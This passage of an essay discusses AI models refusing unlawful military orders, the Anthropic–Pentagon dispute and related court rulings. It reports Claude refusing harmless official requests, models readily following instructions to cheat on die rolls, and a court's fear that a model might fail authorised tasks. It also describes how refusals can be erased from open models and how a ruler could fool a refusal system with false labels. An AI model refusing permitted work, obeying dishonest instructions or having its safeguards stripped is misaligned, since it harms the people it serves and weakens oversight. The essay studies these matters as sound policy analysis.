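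The law could enforce these duties before or after an agent is deployed. Beforehand, an agency could refuse to buy an agent that had not passed independent tests, and a legislature could forbid spending on one. Afterwards, courts could order developers and users to pay for the harm an agent did, or to withdraw it. For a government's own agents, the checks before deployment matter more, because immunity may defeat a lawsuit and a lawsuit would not stop a ruler who had already used drones to seize power.

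### Rules for an automated army

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups. They also recommend that systems that do AI research refuse to build secret loyalties into other systems. Otherwise the head of an AI company could have each generation of models train the next to be secretly loyal to him, and such models could eventually control an army's robots. They recommend that governments keep official AI from serving a political party's interests, buy military AI from several suppliers, and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

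This last rule is the most useful one because it works even if the machines cannot interpret the law. If five officers each control eighty drones, a president who wants to use all four hundred once again needs five people, each of whom has a duty to refuse. It is hard to decide how many drones are enough for a coup, since a few dozen might be enough to hold a parliament building for one night.

In a 2021 article, the legal scholars Francis Grimal and Michael Pollard asked whether robots should refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful, that otherwise break the law of war or the rules of engagement, or that seem immoral. They compared a robot that refuses to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's mistake and which people generally welcome.

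Letting machines override people can be dangerous. In 2018 and 2019, anti-stall software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners acted on false sensor readings and repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 346 people died in the crashes. That software took control, however, whereas a robot that refuses to fire does nothing. A machine's power to correct people should therefore stop at refusal, as a soldier's duty to refuse does.

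### How models respond to illegal instructions

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to give refusal rates for unlawful military orders. The nearest evidence is a study of petty cheating, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), in which Nils Köbis and colleagues had people instruct either a human or a language model to report the results of die rolls, where higher numbers earned more money. The models were far more likely than the humans to follow instructions to cheat fully. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

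Lying about dice is far less serious than shooting prisoners, and developers train models much harder against helping with violence. But the result is consistent with the worry about conscience, since some of the human agents balked at a small fraud that the models readily committed.

The evidence from government use concerns the opposite error, refusing harmless work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude refused some official requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted descriptions of violence. These refusals do not show that Claude would refuse to help with a crime, because a model that rejects harmless work for its alarming wording can still help with a massacre described in bland terms.

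A proper test of refusal would use pairs of orders that differ in one fact, such as whether the men on a wreck are armed, and would count both wrongful obedience and wrongful refusal. The testers should also repeat the orders with a lawyer's approval attached, with false intelligence, and as a series of innocent-looking steps, since a leader would try all of these.

### Would an army buy it, and could a ruler undo it?

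Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in early 2026 that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Other defence ministers probably agree. But armies already teach soldiers to refuse criminal orders, and a machine that refused only manifestly unlawful orders would not stop an army from doing anything lawful. A president also has a selfish reason to want such machines, because they would refuse orders from a general who tried to overthrow him. He will want an exception for his own orders, so a legislature should settle the matter before anyone owns a fleet of these machines.

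Another objection is that only people can make legal judgments. This is a good reason not to let machines decide how many civilian deaths a military advantage can justify, or other questions on which experienced lawyers disagree. The duty to refuse demands much less, because nineteen-year-old privates have always had to be able to follow it. A drone that refused to fire on an unarmed crowd or on people who had surrendered, and left the harder questions to its commander, would meet the standard for a private. The commander would still have to judge whether the order was lawful before giving it.

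A ruler could also have the refusals removed. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in thirteen openly available chat models depended largely on a single direction in each model's internal activity. Erasing that direction stopped most refusals and did little damage to the models' other abilities. Anyone with a copy of such a model and some technical skill can do this, so training models to refuse will not by itself stop a determined government.

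Retraining a fleet still takes time and people. President Yoon had less than three hours before the lawmakers voted, too little time to alter and test the software of hundreds of drones. He would have had to do it beforehand, with engineers who might ask why the drones needed to stop recognising civilians. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could dismantle many safeguards on his way to power, but they think he could not remove some of them alone, such as limits that the supplier enforces technically. A law could help by requiring two institutions, say the defence ministry and a parliamentary inspector, to approve every change to the model.

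A machine designed to refuse unlawful orders is easier to deceive than a human soldier. A president could label the crowd outside parliament as armed insurgents, and planning software with access only to a database could not detect the lie. A drone's camera might show that nobody has a gun. Soldiers can be misled too, as they were before My Lai, but the drone's records could later show prosecutors exactly what the president entered.

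Law-following AI protects people least where the law permits the abuse. A robot that applied East Germany's border law as the state interpreted it would have shot fugitives too. German judges later set that law aside, but it would be rash to let a drone do the same. It would be relying on its makers' values to determine which laws are unjust. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to values because they consider it a more legitimate standard. Their argument is convincing in a country with free elections and independent courts, but much less so once a ruler controls both.

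Copies of one model would also tend to fail together, which removes the benefit of passing an order through several people, as the arithmetic for South Korea showed. Any trick that gets one drone to fire will probably work on the other 399. Buying from several suppliers helps, but less than it seems to if they train their models on similar data.

### When the machine is wrong to refuse

A wrongful refusal can also kill people. A drone that does not fire on a gunman because he is near civilians may let him shoot them. Manifestly unlawful orders are also rare, so most refusals by even an accurate system would be mistakes. Suppose one order in 10,000 is manifestly unlawful, and the system refuses 99 per cent of unlawful orders but also 1 per cent of lawful ones. For every 10,000 orders, it would refuse about 100 lawful ones and one unlawful one.

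How much this matters depends on what happens after a refusal. The system could pass the decision to a named officer, who could carry out the order by operating the weapon himself. The hundred mistaken refusals would then usually cause delays of minutes, and the one criminal order could be carried out only by a person with a duty to refuse it. A president whose four hundred drones all refused would have to find hundreds of operators. But officers who have overruled a hundred false alarms will tend to overrule the next refusal without much thought. A handover would also be too slow for a ship defending itself against missiles, which has only seconds to act, but orders to shoot down missiles are hardly ever criminal, so such systems could do without the refusal.

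### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see directly what the Pentagon did with the model.

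In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued partly that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also said, in remarks quoted by Salon (2026), that constitutional protections in the armed forces depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders", and that fully autonomous weapons might remove them. Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026) reports his warning that one leader could command 10 million drones.

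The Pentagon replied that private companies should not decide how the country fights. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael also raised a practical concern, saying that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

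The democratic argument has force because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic's limits also covered uses that may well be lawful, so it was claiming more than a soldier's duty to refuse crimes. But a company that declines a contract doesn't stop the army from doing anything. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth himself said it had many to choose from.

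Limiting a contract to "lawful" uses also restricts the government less than it appears to, because the government decides first what is lawful. The administration says its boat strikes are lawful, for example. A supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have no clear ground to object to the strikes until a court ruled, and might never learn how its model had contributed to them.

Some observers thought the dispute was unnecessary. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* said that language models are poorly suited to autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon was not planning to use them that way. Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn’t the Hero We Need* doubts that Anthropic's policy could prevent the horrors an army with AI might inflict. That doubt is reasonable, because the company could not see whether the Pentagon kept its promise.

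### Two statutes and two rulings

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats implied both that Claude endangered national security and that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

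Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found no sign of such a risk. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. She also found that officials had punished the company for criticising the government, in breach of the First Amendment, without first giving it a fair hearing. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written "we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract.

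On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the case under the other statute, which the judges read as requiring no bad motive. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to fail to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

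On free speech, Katsas relied on the sequence of events, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on military AI for years, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million and acted against it only when the negotiations failed. This is good evidence that the contract mattered, but it does not explain why Hegseth went so much further than ending it.

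Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the statute treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems to fit a supply security law better, because a buyer who knows of a limit in advance can buy something else. But the majority has an answer to Lin's point about access. A company that cannot access a deployed model can still train the next one to refuse more, and tests may not reveal every refusal.

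The majority's reasoning could also affect law-following AI. A model designed by its maker to refuse illegal orders will sometimes refuse a lawful one by mistake. If motive is irrelevant, a defence secretary could try to exclude that maker as a supply chain risk, even if it had accepted "all lawful uses". The court did not decide such a case, and a statute requiring law-following systems would change the outcome.

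The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using it. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's argument that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and by 20 November the full court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

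### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the contract permits the use of its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood at the time, so a later change of policy would not loosen the limit.

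That limit is narrower than Anthropic's because the existing directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each target. In an internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". OpenAI said it would run its models through its own cloud service, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved, an arrangement that Anthropic's contract lacked. This might let OpenAI notice and block a forbidden use, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But OpenAI might not defy the Pentagon during a war, particularly after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

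### Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic published what it calls a constitution, a document describing how it wants Claude to behave. The document says that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic itself gives the instruction, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. An absolute prohibition covers only the most extreme attempts to gain control over society. For lesser attempts, Claude must judge whether the power is legitimate by considering whether the person seeking it uses a fair process, remains answerable to courts and elections, and acts openly.

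President Yoon's order to remove lawmakers before they could vote would fail at least the first two of these questions. A subtler plan might pass them, and then much would depend on the model's judgment.

| Approach | What it rules out | Who applies the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law-following AI | Illegal acts | The model |
| Anthropic's contract | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | The Pentagon |
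| OpenAI's agreement | Directing autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control, among other uses | The Pentagon, with OpenAI's software and staff |
| Claude's constitution | Helping to seize power illegitimately, even if lawful | The model |

The constitution goes further than law-following AI because it accounts for laws that fail to prevent an abuse of power. That would help against a ruler who has rewritten the law, but it also lets a company decide what a government's software will do based on the company's own idea of legitimacy, which is close to what Hegseth complained about. The constitution limits this danger by telling Claude to refuse openly and not to deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

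It may not apply to armies. Anthropic wrote it for the models it offers to the general public, and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov is a specialised model. According to Lin's ruling, it has some of the commercial version's safeguards, but its monitoring software cannot intervene and only logs risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The public therefore cannot know whether the version built for soldiers would refuse to help seal off a parliament. Congress could find out by having independent testers give the model that order before the Pentagon deploys it.
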